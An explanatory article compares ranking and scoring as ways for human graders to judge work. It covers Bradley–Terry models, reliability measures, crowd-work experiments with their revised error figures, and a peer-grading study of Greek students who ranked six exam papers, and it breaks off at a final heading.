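# Ranking versus scoring by human graders: what small experiments show about consistency and accuracy

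## What graders are asked to do and how their judgments are compared

Essays, research proposals, translations and chatbot answers have no answer key, so people have to judge how good they are. A grader can score or rank them. Scoring, or cardinal judgment, means giving a piece of work a number or a level on a fixed scale, such as 14 marks out of 20. Ranking, or ordinal judgment, means putting two or more pieces in order without saying how far apart they are. Exam boards in England mostly score. Since the early 2000s, researchers in educational assessment have tried ranking as a replacement for marks. Developers of AI systems now collect both kinds of judgment from paid annotators.

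*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) describes the two versions of ranking that exam researchers use. In a paired comparison, the grader sees two essays and picks the better one. In rank ordering, the grader sorts a group of three or more from best to worst. The set of items that one grader sees and ranks together is called a bundle (exam boards call it a pack), so a paired comparison is a ranking with a bundle of two. Graders usually cannot declare ties in either version.

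### Four essays and two graders

Suppose that two teachers, Ruth and Omar, score the same four essays out of 20.

| Essay | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 11 |
| B | 14 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 12 | 8 |

The two teachers give no essay the same score, but their scores put the essays in the same order: A, B, C, D. The scores differ because Ruth is more lenient and has a wider spread. Leniency is a grader's habit of scoring higher or lower than others across all items, and Ruth gives four marks more on average. Spread is how much of the scale a grader uses. Neighbouring essays are four marks apart in Ruth's scores and two in Omar's. If the teachers had ranked the essays instead, their rankings would have been identical.

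This does little harm while both teachers score every essay. But Walland and Benton explain that detailed mark schemes take so much time that an exam board typically gives each essay to a single marker. The student then depends on that marker's leniency. If Ruth marks only A and C, and Omar marks only B and D, the scores are A 18, C 10, B 9 and D 5. Essay C finishes ahead of B, although both teachers think B is better.

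Statistics can correct some of this. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) rescaled scores by subtracting each marker's mean and dividing by that marker's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). This works perfectly for the full table above. Ruth's standard deviation is 4.47 and Omar's is 2.24, so essay A comes out at 1.34 for both of them, and the other three essays match as well. Rescaling fails when each teacher marks only two essays. A and B both come out at +1 and C and D both at −1, because Ruth happened to get the better essay at each level and rescaling removes that difference too. The method needs either shared essays or batches large and random enough to be of about equal quality. Benton and Gallacher point out that modern on-screen marking already distributes scripts at random, which makes the adjustment easy,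 but that exam boards rarely make it.

If Omar instead gives C a 9 and B a 7, his order becomes A, C, B, D. Four essays form six pairs, and the teachers now disagree on the order of one pair, B and C. The Kendall distance counts such pairs, so here it is 1. It would be 0 for identical rankings and 6 for reversed ones.

A rank correlation expresses the same kind of agreement on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between the two positions of each item, squares it and adds up the squares:

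rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is 4, and B and C have each moved by one place, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. One swap between neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.2 because the set is so small; with 60 essays, the correlation would still round to 1.000. The measure uses only positions, so it ignores leniency and spread, which makes it convenient for studies that compare marks with rankings. *Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017), a study by Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, used it throughout. Rescaling the marks cannot remove the disagreement over B and C, because the teachers differ about which essay is better. That difference shows up in rankings as well as in scores.

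### Why separate rankings need shared items

Ranking removes the effect of a grader's leniency, but rankings can't be compared when graders read different essays. If Ruth ranks essay A above B and Omar ranks C above D, six orders of the four essays fit their judgments, including one that places both essays Omar read above both that Ruth read. Scores from separate graders are at least roughly comparable if the graders have learned the same scale.

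A third judgment that links the two pairs can fix the full order. If someone compares B with C and prefers B, only the order A, B, C, D remains. Walland and Benton call a design "connected" when every essay is compared with every other one, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. Connection is a minimum requirement and does not guarantee a full order. If the third judgment had been between A and C, and A had won, three orders would still fit. Holmes and colleagues describe how researchers who use larger bundles therefore mix items between graders so that each bundle contains some linking scripts. Their own study added anchors, examples of known quality shown to graders as fixed reference points. When every grader places new essays among the same anchors, the anchors link their rankings.

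### From comparisons to a scale

With real graders the judgments also conflict. One prefers B to C, another C to B, and somebody prefers C to A. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns many such paired comparisons into one quality value per item. If A has the value a and B the value b, then

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Take a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The difference is 1, and the probability that a grader prefers A is 2.718/3.718, or 0.73. Equal values give 0.5; a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, put the same relation in words: the difference in quality equals the logarithm of the odds that graders will judge A the better.

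In practice, researchers know which items won and need to estimate their values. A computer starts with provisional values, calculates how many comparisons each item should have won, and adjusts the values until those numbers match the actual wins. The resulting values show how far apart the items are, which no single grader stated. The computer can estimate these distances because graders disagree. If essay A beats essay B in three comparisons out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If A wins every time, the comparisons between those two essays show only that the gap is large.

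In this formula, a lenient grader who sees every essay as better by the same amount adds that amount to both a and b, so the difference stays the same. Differences in criteria do not cancel out in this way, and Whitehouse and Pollitt acknowledge that graders must share an idea of what counts as good. Bundles without shared items create another problem. If nobody has compared A or B with C or D, adding 5 to the values of A and B leaves every probability in the data unchanged. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, state the general condition that the data cannot determine the values unless the comparisons connect all the items.

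A connected design can still leave out most pairs. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 150 essays, that means 750 comparisons, although there are 11,175 possible pairs.

### Consistency

Consistency is how far graders agree with each other, or with themselves on a second occasion. For scores, and for rankings in which every grader orders the whole set, researchers can correlate one grader with another, as with Ruth and Omar. Paired comparisons rarely allow this because each grader sees only a few of the pairs. Researchers instead report scale separation reliability, which estimates the share of variance in the fitted quality values that reflects real differences between items rather than measurement error. It describes a scale built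 from the pooled judgments of many graders, so it can be high even when any two of them would often disagree.

If the fitted values have a variance of 2.0 and the error variance is 0.4, the reliability is (2.0 − 0.4)/2.0 = 0.8. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, examined what such a number means in practice. They took data from 26 groups of graders, split each group in two in up to a thousand ways, and fitted a separate scale to each half. The reliability of one half was fairly close to the correlation between the two halves, which suggests that if a panel's reliability is 0.8, another panel of the same size would produce a scale correlating at roughly 0.8 with the first. The match is loose in any one case. Jones, Swan and Pollitt, in *Assessing mathematical problem solving using comparative judgement*, had groups of 12 and 11 mathematics educators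 compare the same 18 exam scripts. The two reliabilities were 0.80 and 0.93, and the correlation between the groups was 0.87.

Pooling graders' judgments can raise these figures considerably. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the reliability of an average of k graders as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single graders. Twelve graders who correlate at only 0.5 produce an average with a reliability of 0.92. So if a comparison study reports 0.9 and a marking study reports 0.5, individual graders may have judged equally well in both. Kinnear and colleagues accept scale separation reliability as a stand-in for agreement between panels, but advise researchers to require 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7. Some ways of choosing the pairs also inflate the figure, as Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma note in *On the bias and stability of the results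 of comparative judgment*.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is how close judgments come to a known truth or an independent standard. If Ruth and Omar both reward neat handwriting, they can grade the essays very consistently but inaccurately. Finding a standard is hard, and the experiments have used four.

Researchers can measure accuracy most directly by choosing or building items whose correct values they know. Five of the seven tasks that Shah and colleagues gave to online workers were of this kind, including estimating the distance between two cities and counting the misspelled words in a paragraph. The drawback is that such quantities are simpler than the quality of an essay. The other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, had no right answer. Shah and colleagues counted disagreement between workers as "error" in those tasks, so the figures for them measure consistency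 rather than accuracy.

Exam researchers often use a senior examiner's judgment as the standard. Holmes and colleagues correlated each examiner's order with that of the principal examiner, who makes the final decision on how to apply the mark scheme. This comparison is sensible for an exam board, whose markers are supposed to reproduce the principal examiner's judgment. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the principal examiner is also a grader with personal preferences.

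A second check is predictive value, the correlation of grades with the same students' results on another, similar test. It does not rely on anyone's opinion of the essay itself. Walland and Benton chose it partly because it does not treat the existing marks as the gold standard. It also applies equally to marks and fitted quality values, which are on different scales. Even flawless grading would not reach a correlation of 1, because a student may write one poor essay and do well in everything else. Predictive value is therefore much better for deciding which of two methods does better on comparable essays than for deciding whether either does well.

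Finally, judgments can be compared with a consensus, the average judgment of many graders. Individual quirks cancel in an average, and Benton and Gallacher found that the mean mark of 17 ordinary markers predicted students' other English results better than the principal examiner's marks did. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that treats one senior person's judgment as the truth. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share, such as one towards handwriting or length.

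### The psychological case for comparison

Besides their argument about leniency, advocates of ranking claim that people are better at comparing than at scoring. For this they usually cite the psychologists Louis Leon Thurstone and Donald Laming.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, published in 1927, assumes that the same object makes a slightly different impression on a person each time. Nobody can observe the impression directly, but a person can say which of two objects made the stronger one, and from many such answers Thurstone could calculate the objects' positions on a scale. Jones and colleagues credit him with discovering that people are very unreliable when they judge a weight or a pitch in isolation and highly reliable when they compare two. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, describe his contribution more modestly,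 as a method of turning comparisons into a scale. On that reading, the law leaves open whether comparisons are better than isolated judgments.

Laming went further in a 2004 book on human judgment, arguing that absolute judgment does not exist. On this view, a teacher who gives an essay 14 is also comparing it, either with a remembered essay or with a mental picture of what a 14 looks like. If so, giving graders a second essay replaces a vague standard with a concrete one that is the same for everyone who sees that pair. Advocates often quote this part of the argument, but Laming thought neither method was good, even though he considered comparison the better one. Kelly and colleagues recall that he called such comparisons "little better than ordinal" and described people without an objective basis for judgment as defenceless against suggestion.

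*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) examines a laboratory task in which a person learns to number a set of tones from lowest to highest, then hears one tone at a time and gives its number. Performance for pitch is limited to about 2.3 bits of information, equivalent to naming five tones without a mistake, even when the listener can tell any two neighbouring tones apart. Moving the tones further apart hardly helps. Answers also lean towards the previous tone. Stewart and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people keep no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes and judge each tone by its difference from the previous one.

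Other psychologists dispute the model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected in *Is absolute identification always relative?* that it could not explain why people are more accurate after a large jump between tones without making its other predictions worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this effect when its parameters are better estimated, though the predicted effect is too small. A later paper, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, reports two further experiments and presents evidence against the comparison account. The dispute is about how listeners make their judgments. Their poor performance on single tones, which matters more for grading, is well established.

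This may not carry over to essays, which differ in many respects and take minutes to read, whereas tones differ in one respect and last a moment. Kelly and colleagues note that a person could take in even Thurstone's handwriting samples and short statements almost at once. A grader comparing two long scripts has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the internal standard that comparison was meant to replace. Jones and Inglis, who have worked with the method for years, replied to Kelly and colleagues in *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), and they too want experiments to settle whether it is valid.

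The psychological case for comparing is best treated as a hypothesis that can be tested. If people judge better by comparing than by scoring, comparison should still give better results when both methods collect the same number of judgments and researchers have adjusted the scores for differences in graders' leniency and spread. Benton and Gallacher think comparison studies do well because they collect many judgments of each essay and combine them with a good statistical model, and they expect scores treated the same way to do as well.

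## Seven crowd-work tasks done by scoring or by comparing

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for pay, to test whether people compare better than they score. In each experiment, they randomly assigned each of 100 workers to a scoring version or a comparing version of the task.

Scorers answered each question with a number. Comparers saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one they thought had the larger answer. In one task, which used 16 distances between cities, a scorer might estimate the miles from San Francisco to Austin, while a comparer decided whether those cities are farther apart than Charlotte and Boston. In other tasks, workers judged the ages of ten people from photographs, the share of a box that a circle filled (25 circles), the number of misspelled words in eight paragraphs, and the frequency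 of ten piano notes. The last two tasks were matters of opinion. Scorers rated ten advertising taglines out of 10 in one, and the relevance of twenty image results for the search "Internet" out of 100 in the other. Workers earned 20 cents per task and needed at least 100 previously approved tasks and an approval rate of 95%.

To compare the two versions, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons. If a scorer wrote 900 miles for Charlotte to Boston and 1,400 for San Francisco to Austin, that counted as judging the second pair of cities to be farther apart. A tie counted as half an error, and guessing would give an error of 50%. Both numbers came from the same worker, so a worker's tendency to score high or low cancels out, and any difference between the versions must have another cause.

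| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

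For search relevance and taglines, "error" means disagreement between workers.

Comparing had lower error and took less time than scoring in all seven tasks. The difference in error was by far the largest for city distances, at 29 percentage points.

### The revised figures

That difference almost disappeared a year later, when *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported the same seven experiments with several different numbers. The journal version (Shah et al., 2016) repeats those numbers.

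| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Gap in points | Gap in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 11 | 12 |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 4 | 4 |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 3 | 29 |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 9 | 11 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 2 | 6 |
| Search relevance | 31% | 35% | 4 | 5 |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | −2 | 2 |

The revision also changed two of the times. The time for comparing paragraphs for spelling went from 144 seconds to 316, and the time for scoring city distances went from 305 seconds to 144. Because 144 seconds moved from one task to the other, at least part of the revision seems to correct a copying mistake. Anyone who cites the 2014 result for city distances should use the later numbers.

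Some of the remaining gaps could be due to chance. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) re-analysed the data from every task except the circles in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, and listed how many answers each dataset contains. For city distances, there are 408 direct comparisons and 392 derived from scores. With those counts, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 5 points for distances, 6 for ages, 8 for piano notes and 10 for spelling. Only the piano gap is larger than its margin. These margins are probably too narrow, because they treat all answers as independent although each worker gave several. The list has no count for the circle task, but its gap is the largest of the seven and hardly changed between the two versions.

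Comparing clearly produced fewer errors than scoring for circles, and probably did for piano notes. Most people can tell which of two circles is bigger or which of two notes is higher, but few have practice stating an area as a fraction of a box or a pitch as a frequency. Some of the scorers' errors may therefore come from using an unfamiliar unit. The gaps were small for ages and distances, which are measured in everyday units.

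### What the time savings measure

With the revised figures, comparers still took between 27% (taglines) and 56% (ages) less time than scorers, but they also gave fewer answers. The counts in Rastogi and colleagues fit a design in which each comparer saw every item once, in separate pairs. For ten photographs, that design would give five comparisons, while a scorer entered ten ages.

Comparing and scoring took about the same time per answer for faces and piano notes. People comparing faces took 31 seconds for five pairs, or 6.2 seconds per comparison, while people scoring them took 70 seconds for ten faces, or 7 seconds per score. For piano notes, a comparison took 13.2 seconds and a score took 13.4. Comparisons took slightly longer than scores for city distances (10.5 seconds against 9) and much longer for taglines (50 against 34).

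Comparing is faster than scoring for having a worker look at every item once, but it has no clear advantage for collecting a set number of judgments. This matters for budgets because a single round of separate pairs compares each face with only one other, which isn't enough to put ten faces in order.

### Why sorted scores are not the same as comparisons

According to a well-known argument, comparing can never beat scoring. Anyone with two scores can sort them to get the order, but nobody can recover the scores from the order. By the data-processing inequality, a general theorem in information theory, processing data cannot increase the information they hold about an unknown quantity. Sorting is a form of processing, so it seems that the best estimate from rankings can at most equal the best estimate from scores.

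The argument assumes that people compare two items by first scoring each one. A worker shown two photographs, for example, would privately think "34" and "36" and then name the second person as the older. Comparisons would then be a coarser version of the same data, and sorted scores would be wrong exactly as often as direct comparisons. Shah and colleagues found more errors in the sorted scores. They conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one, and they cite the experiments on tones by Stewart, Brown and Chater in support. The theorem remains true, but it does not apply here because the comparisons are not processed scores.

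The revised figures weaken this evidence, since sorted scores did slightly better for taglines and most of the other gaps are small. Rastogi and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. For each pair of items, they compared how often direct comparisons and sorted scores favoured the first item, then combined the differences over all pairs into one number. They then shuffled the answers between the two groups thousands of times to see how often chance alone produced a number that large.

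For the six datasets together, only 0.3% of the shuffles gave a result at least as extreme as the real one (p = 0.003), so the two kinds of answer do differ. When each dataset was tested separately, only the ages judged from photographs showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). The other p-values were 0.083 for taglines, 0.187 for search relevance, 0.514 for piano notes, 0.657 for spelling and 0.75 for distances. Much of the combined result may therefore come from the age judgments. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of answer differ more in subjective tasks, in which they include judging ages, but six tasks are too few to establish this.

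A high p-value does not show that two forms are equivalent, especially with so little data. The piano task has only 500 answers spread over 45 possible pairs, and a test that looks for any kind of difference in any pair can miss a moderate shift across all of them. The test also detects differences in either direction, so a low p-value does not mean that comparing is more accurate. The re-analysis does support the narrower point about the data-processing argument, that people's comparisons, at least for ages, are not what their scores would predict. The high p-value for distances also fits a gap of 3 points much better than one of 29.

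### One bit per comparison

Fewer errors per answer may not lead to better final estimates. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it yields at most one bit of information. A relevance score with 100 possible values could yield up to 6.6 bits, although much of that will be noise. Shah and colleagues used two simple models to weigh the lower noise of comparisons against the extra detail in scores.

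In the scoring model, each score is the item's true quality plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σc. In the comparing model, which goes back to Thurstone, the grader perceives the difference between two items' true qualities plus a random error with standard deviation σo, and reports only which item seems better. The Bradley–Terry model is closely related but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

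For each model, Shah and colleagues asked how large the average squared error is when the best possible method of estimation meets the least favourable set of true qualities. Statisticians call this quantity the minimax risk. For scores the answer is simple. If graders give n scores, spread evenly over d items, each item gets n/d of them, and averaging divides the noise variance by that number:

squared error per item, scoring = d × σc² / n

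If ten items receive 200 scores in total, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean squared error of the estimates is 10 × 4/200 = 0.2, so they are typically off by about 0.45 points.

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Shah and colleagues could prove only a lower and an upper limit:

0.0008κ × d × σo² / n ≤ squared error per item, comparing ≤ (5/κ²) × d × σo² / n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)), where B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The value of κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the items move further apart relative to the noise, because comparisons that almost always have the same winner give little information about the size of the gap.

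The quantities d and n appear in the same way in both results. Doubling the number of judgments halves the error for scores and both limits for comparisons. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice between scores and comparisons depends on the noise in each and on how far apart the items are, not on the number of items or judgments. The same form should therefore be better in both small and large projects, provided the noise and the spacing of the items stay the same.

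The constants are too loose to show whether scoring or comparing is more accurate. Even in the best case, with κ at 0.25, the upper limit is 80 × d × σo²/n and the lower limit is 0.0002 × d × σo²/n, which differ by a factor of 400,000. If B equals σo, the factor is more than 500 million. The theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, and that scoring is better only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as scores. Real tasks fall between these thresholds. Comparers got 6% wrong in the circle task, but they would have made almost no mistakes if scores had been nine times as noisy as comparisons. Shah et al. leave the exact threshold to future work.

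The table of errors also does not establish that σo is smaller than σc, because sorting two scores involves the noise in both. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.41, times that of a single score, so a comparison can be noisier than one score and still be right more often than two sorted scores. In their 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues used the experiments to justify assuming that σo is smaller than σc. In the journal version, they draw the weaker conclusion that σo is smaller than 1.41 × σc.

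### Estimates from five workers

The theory did not settle the question, so the estimates are better evidence. Shah and colleagues drew five scorers and five comparers at random, fitted the matching model to each group's answers, and compared the resulting estimates with the true values. They repeated this 100 times. Only three of the seven tasks were suitable, because taglines and search results have no true values, each worker had seen different circles, and the age comparisons did not connect all the photographs.

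They rescaled the true values and the estimates to range from −1 to 1 and calculated the average squared difference between them. They also calculated the Kendall coefficient, a rank correlation that equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall coefficient, comparing | Kendall coefficient, scoring |
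|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparing gave a better order than scoring in all three tasks. It also had lower squared error for distances and piano notes, while scoring had slightly lower squared error for spelling. Shah and colleagues see this as support for their theory, because the error rates of the two methods were most similar for spelling.

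The results varied widely from one group of five to the next. For squared error, the standard deviations over the 100 draws were 0.122 (comparing) and 0.207 (scoring) for spelling, and 0.302 and 0.279 for piano notes. The differences of 0.008 and 0.064 are much smaller than these. The Kendall coefficients had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.24, so the advantage in ordering was also modest for spelling and piano notes. Later versions of the paper give much smaller margins for the same averages, such as 0.035 in place of 0.122. Each is the square root of the 2014 figure, divided by ten, apparently to convert the figures into standard errors over the 100 draws. Such a standard error measures the precision of the overall average, so the larger figures are more useful to someone who plans to hire five workers.

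Only the city distances show a difference well beyond this variation, and they are the task with the doubtful data. A Kendall coefficient of 0.085 means that the pooled scores put 46% of the pairs in the wrong order. That matches the error rate for single scorers in the 2014 table, which the later papers revised to 20% without changing the pooled estimates. If individual scorers order about 80% of pairs correctly, the average of five should not do much worse, unless a few people with wild guesses dominated it. The distance result is therefore weak evidence for comparing, because either the pooled figures still contain the old mistake or a plain average was a poor way to combine these scores.

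The design favoured scoring in one respect, because a group of five comparers supplied half as many answers as a group of five scorers. In the spelling task, the comparers made 20 comparisons and the scorers gave 40 scores. This meant five comparisons per paragraph, half of what Kinnear, Jones and Davies consider generally enough. The comparers also needed less time, about 26 minutes in total against 44. With equal working time, comparing might have done better than scoring on spelling too.

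### Piloting both forms

Shah and colleagues end by recommending a pilot before a large project, in which a few answers are collected in each form on items whose true values are known. They advise estimating the noise from these answers and using comparisons if they are not too noisy. A pilot is a good idea, but their bounds are too wide to determine how much noise is too much. A better pilot would spend equal paid time on each form, compute final estimates from both, and check which estimates are closer to the true values.

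"A few" answers will rarely be enough either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 29%, as with the piano notes, a pilot needs about 350 independent answers in each form. To detect a difference between 17% and 20%, as with the distances, it needs about 2,600 in each. A small pilot can show that one form is much worse than the other. If it shows no clear difference, it is reasonable to choose by cost and convenience. The rule also requires items that resemble the real ones and have known answers, which is a problem for work such as taglines.

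A later experiment suggests that the method of combining scores deserves as much attention as the choice between scoring and comparing. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues (2020) showed 300 Mechanical Turk workers pictures of 50 to 79 dots. Each worker ranked sets of two to six pictures by number of dots, then estimated the number in each of the same pictures, shown one at a time in random order. The researchers combined the answers in nine ways and checked how well each method recovered the true order of 30 pictures.

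Plain averages and medians of the numerical estimates were always among the three worst methods for ordering the pictures. Shah and colleagues had used the plain average, since fitting their scoring model amounts to taking it. But another method that used only the numerical estimates was among the three best, ahead of every method that used only rankings. It finds the values whose differences best match the differences between each worker's own estimates, so guessing 20 dots too high on every picture does no harm. The other two of the best three used both rankings and estimates, and one of them had the most consistent results across ordering the pictures and estimating the numbers. For estimating the numbers, the plain average was best once about 30 people had judged each picture.

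These results are evidence against the idea that scores produce poor rankings. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, some of the scorers' disadvantage in the pooled estimates may have come from averaging. But the dot experiment cannot show how well scoring works alone, because every worker had ranked the pictures before estimating the number of dots and may have remembered which ones seemed to have the most.

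## Students ranking six exam papers with a known correct order

Circles, piano notes and city distances have true values, but the true order of work that needs human graders is usually unknown. For *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris wrote the exam papers themselves so that they would know the correct order. They ran two experiments with computer science students at the University of Patras in Greece, 136 in spring 2015 and 241 in spring 2016. Each student ranked six papers. The 2016 conference version covers only the first experiment, while the 2020 journal version covers both and includes every student's ranking.

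The researchers wanted to know whether peer grading could work in online courses with tens of thousands of students, where professional graders would cost too much. They favour ranking over marks because students have little practice in giving marks and can improve their own standing by marking everyone else low. Ranking prevents this because a grader cannot place every paper low.

The students were taking a course on computational complexity. For the 2015 experiment, the researchers invented an exam with three questions and wrote 16 answers to the first, 12 to the second and 8 to the third. Combining them in every possible way gave 16 × 12 × 8 = 1,536 papers. Some answers were excellent, some had a small gap or a sloppy write-up, and others were completely wrong or blank. The researchers sorted the answers into seven levels of correctness for question 1, six for question 2 and five for question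 3. They changed these numbers slightly in 2016. Students earned a bonus for ranking their bundle of six, and they also took the ordinary midterm exam.

### How a bundle gets one correct order

Knowing how good each answer is does not settle which paper is better overall. Take three papers, with a higher number meaning a more correct answer:

| Paper | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
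| A | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Paper A scores one point higher than Paper B on question 1 and two points higher on question 3, and they tie on question 2. If the questions have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, A leads B by w₁ + 2w₃, so A is the better paper for any positive weights.

Papers A and C are harder to order. A is three levels ahead on question 1, but C is one level ahead on question 2. A's lead is 3w₁ − w₂, so A ranks higher if the questions count equally, and C ranks higher if question 2 counts more than three times as much as question 1. Two competent teachers could disagree about this pair without either misreading an answer.

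Caragiannis and colleagues chose the six papers in each bundle so that no paper beat another on one question and lose to it on a different one, and any two papers differed on at least one question. The papers could therefore be ordered so that each was at least as good as the next on all three questions. This was the only correct order, and nobody had to decide how much each question was worth.

This experiment is an unusually direct test of accuracy because the correct order of the papers in the Patras bundles was known, so every departure from it was a mistake. When graders are compared with a senior examiner instead, a different order may only reflect different priorities.

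A drawback of this design is that students never had to weigh a strong answer to one question against a weak answer to another. If papers combined answers at random and all levels were equally frequent, about 60% of pairs would require this trade-off. The share would be lower in a real class, because good students tend to do well on every question, but graders would still meet such pairs regularly and would probably disagree about them more than about any others.

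The rule also made the task easier for students who understood only part of the material, because whenever two papers differed on a question, the better paper had the better answer. A student who could judge only question 1 would still correctly order every pair that differed on it. In an ordinary bundle, the same student would be wrong about any pair where the other two questions outweighed the first.

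### Where the students put each paper

Caragiannis and colleagues summarised the rankings in what they call a noise matrix, a table of how often students put each paper in each place. Each row below stands for a paper's correct place and each column for the place students gave it. (The main text of the article describes rows and columns the other way round, but the individual rankings fit this reading.) The figures for 2015, in per cent, are:

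| Correct place | Put 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | **46** | 26 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 21 | **32** | 23 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 3rd | 16 | 19 | **26** | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| 4th | 10 | 12 | 19 | **24** | 28 | 7 |
| 5th | 4 | 7 | 14 | 22 | **30** | 23 |
| 6th | 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 16 | **52** |

The top row shows where students placed the best paper in each bundle, with 46% putting it first, 26% second, and 6% last. The correct placements, in bold on the diagonal, average 35%, compared with 17% for random ranking. Students had particular trouble with the fourth-best paper, which they put fifth more often than fourth.

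The 2016 students did much better:

| Correct place | Put 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | **62** | 22 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2nd | 18 | **49** | 19 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 3rd | 7 | 15 | **46** | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 4th | 7 | 7 | 14 | **43** | 21 | 8 |
| 5th | 5 | 5 | 9 | 16 | **47** | 18 |
| 6th | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 20 | **66** |

Students put 52% of papers in exactly the right place, and most of their errors were small. They put 71% of papers within one place of the correct position in 2015 and 83% in 2016, compared with the 44% expected from random ranking.

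In both years students placed the best and worst papers more accurately than those in between. This pattern would appear even if excellent and terrible work were no easier to recognise than average work, because the best paper can only be ranked too low, while the third-best can be ranked too high or too low. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated graders whose chance of judging a pair correctly did not depend on the two papers' positions in the correct order. Those graders put the best and worst papers in the right place 63% of the time and the two middle papers 49% of the time, much like the 2016 class.

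Counting papers in their exact place is a strict measure, because moving one paper can shift several others. A student who moves the best paper to the bottom and keeps the rest in order gets all six places wrong but reverses only five of the 15 pairs. The Kendall distance avoids this problem by counting reversed pairs. Students reversed an average of 4.0 pairs in 2015 and 2.6 in 2016, compared with 7.5 for random ranking, so they had about 74% of pairs right in 2015 and 83% in 2016. Completely correct rankings rose from 7 out of 136 to 38 out of 241.

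A few rankings were very bad, which the averages don't show. Eleven students in 2015 and twelve in 2016 reversed more than half of their pairs, and some of their rankings were almost the exact reverse of the correct order. One 2016 student, who scored 9.5 out of 10 in the midterm, reversed 13 of the 15 pairs. That student may have understood the papers but listed them from worst to best.

### Exam grades hardly predicted grading errors

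Students' midterm grades were barely related to how accurately they ranked the papers. Caragiannis and colleagues call it reasonable to assume a strong link between knowing the subject and grading well, and they built this link into some of their simulations. Across the real class, however, the correlation between midterm grade and number of reversed pairs was only about −0.10 in 2015 and −0.03 in 2016, where a negative number means that students with better grades made fewer errors. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with correlations between −0.26 and 0.07 in 2015 and between −0.16 and 0.10 in 2016.

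The very best students may be an exception. Caragiannis and colleagues remarked in 2016 that students who excelled in the exam also graded very well, and the four who scored at least 9.5 in the 2015 midterm reversed only five pairs in total. But the eleven who scored that high in 2016 averaged 2.8 reversed pairs, slightly more than the class as a whole, or 1.8 without the student who may have ranked the papers backwards. Both groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

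The true correlation between knowledge and grading skill is probably somewhat stronger than the measured ones. Each student ranked only one bundle, and bundles can differ in difficulty, so one count of reversed pairs measures grading skill only roughly. The rule about permitted pairs may have weakened the measured correlations further by letting students with partial knowledge find the right order. Still, an instructor would have gained little in either class by giving more weight to rankings from students with high exam grades.

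### Why the 2016 class did better

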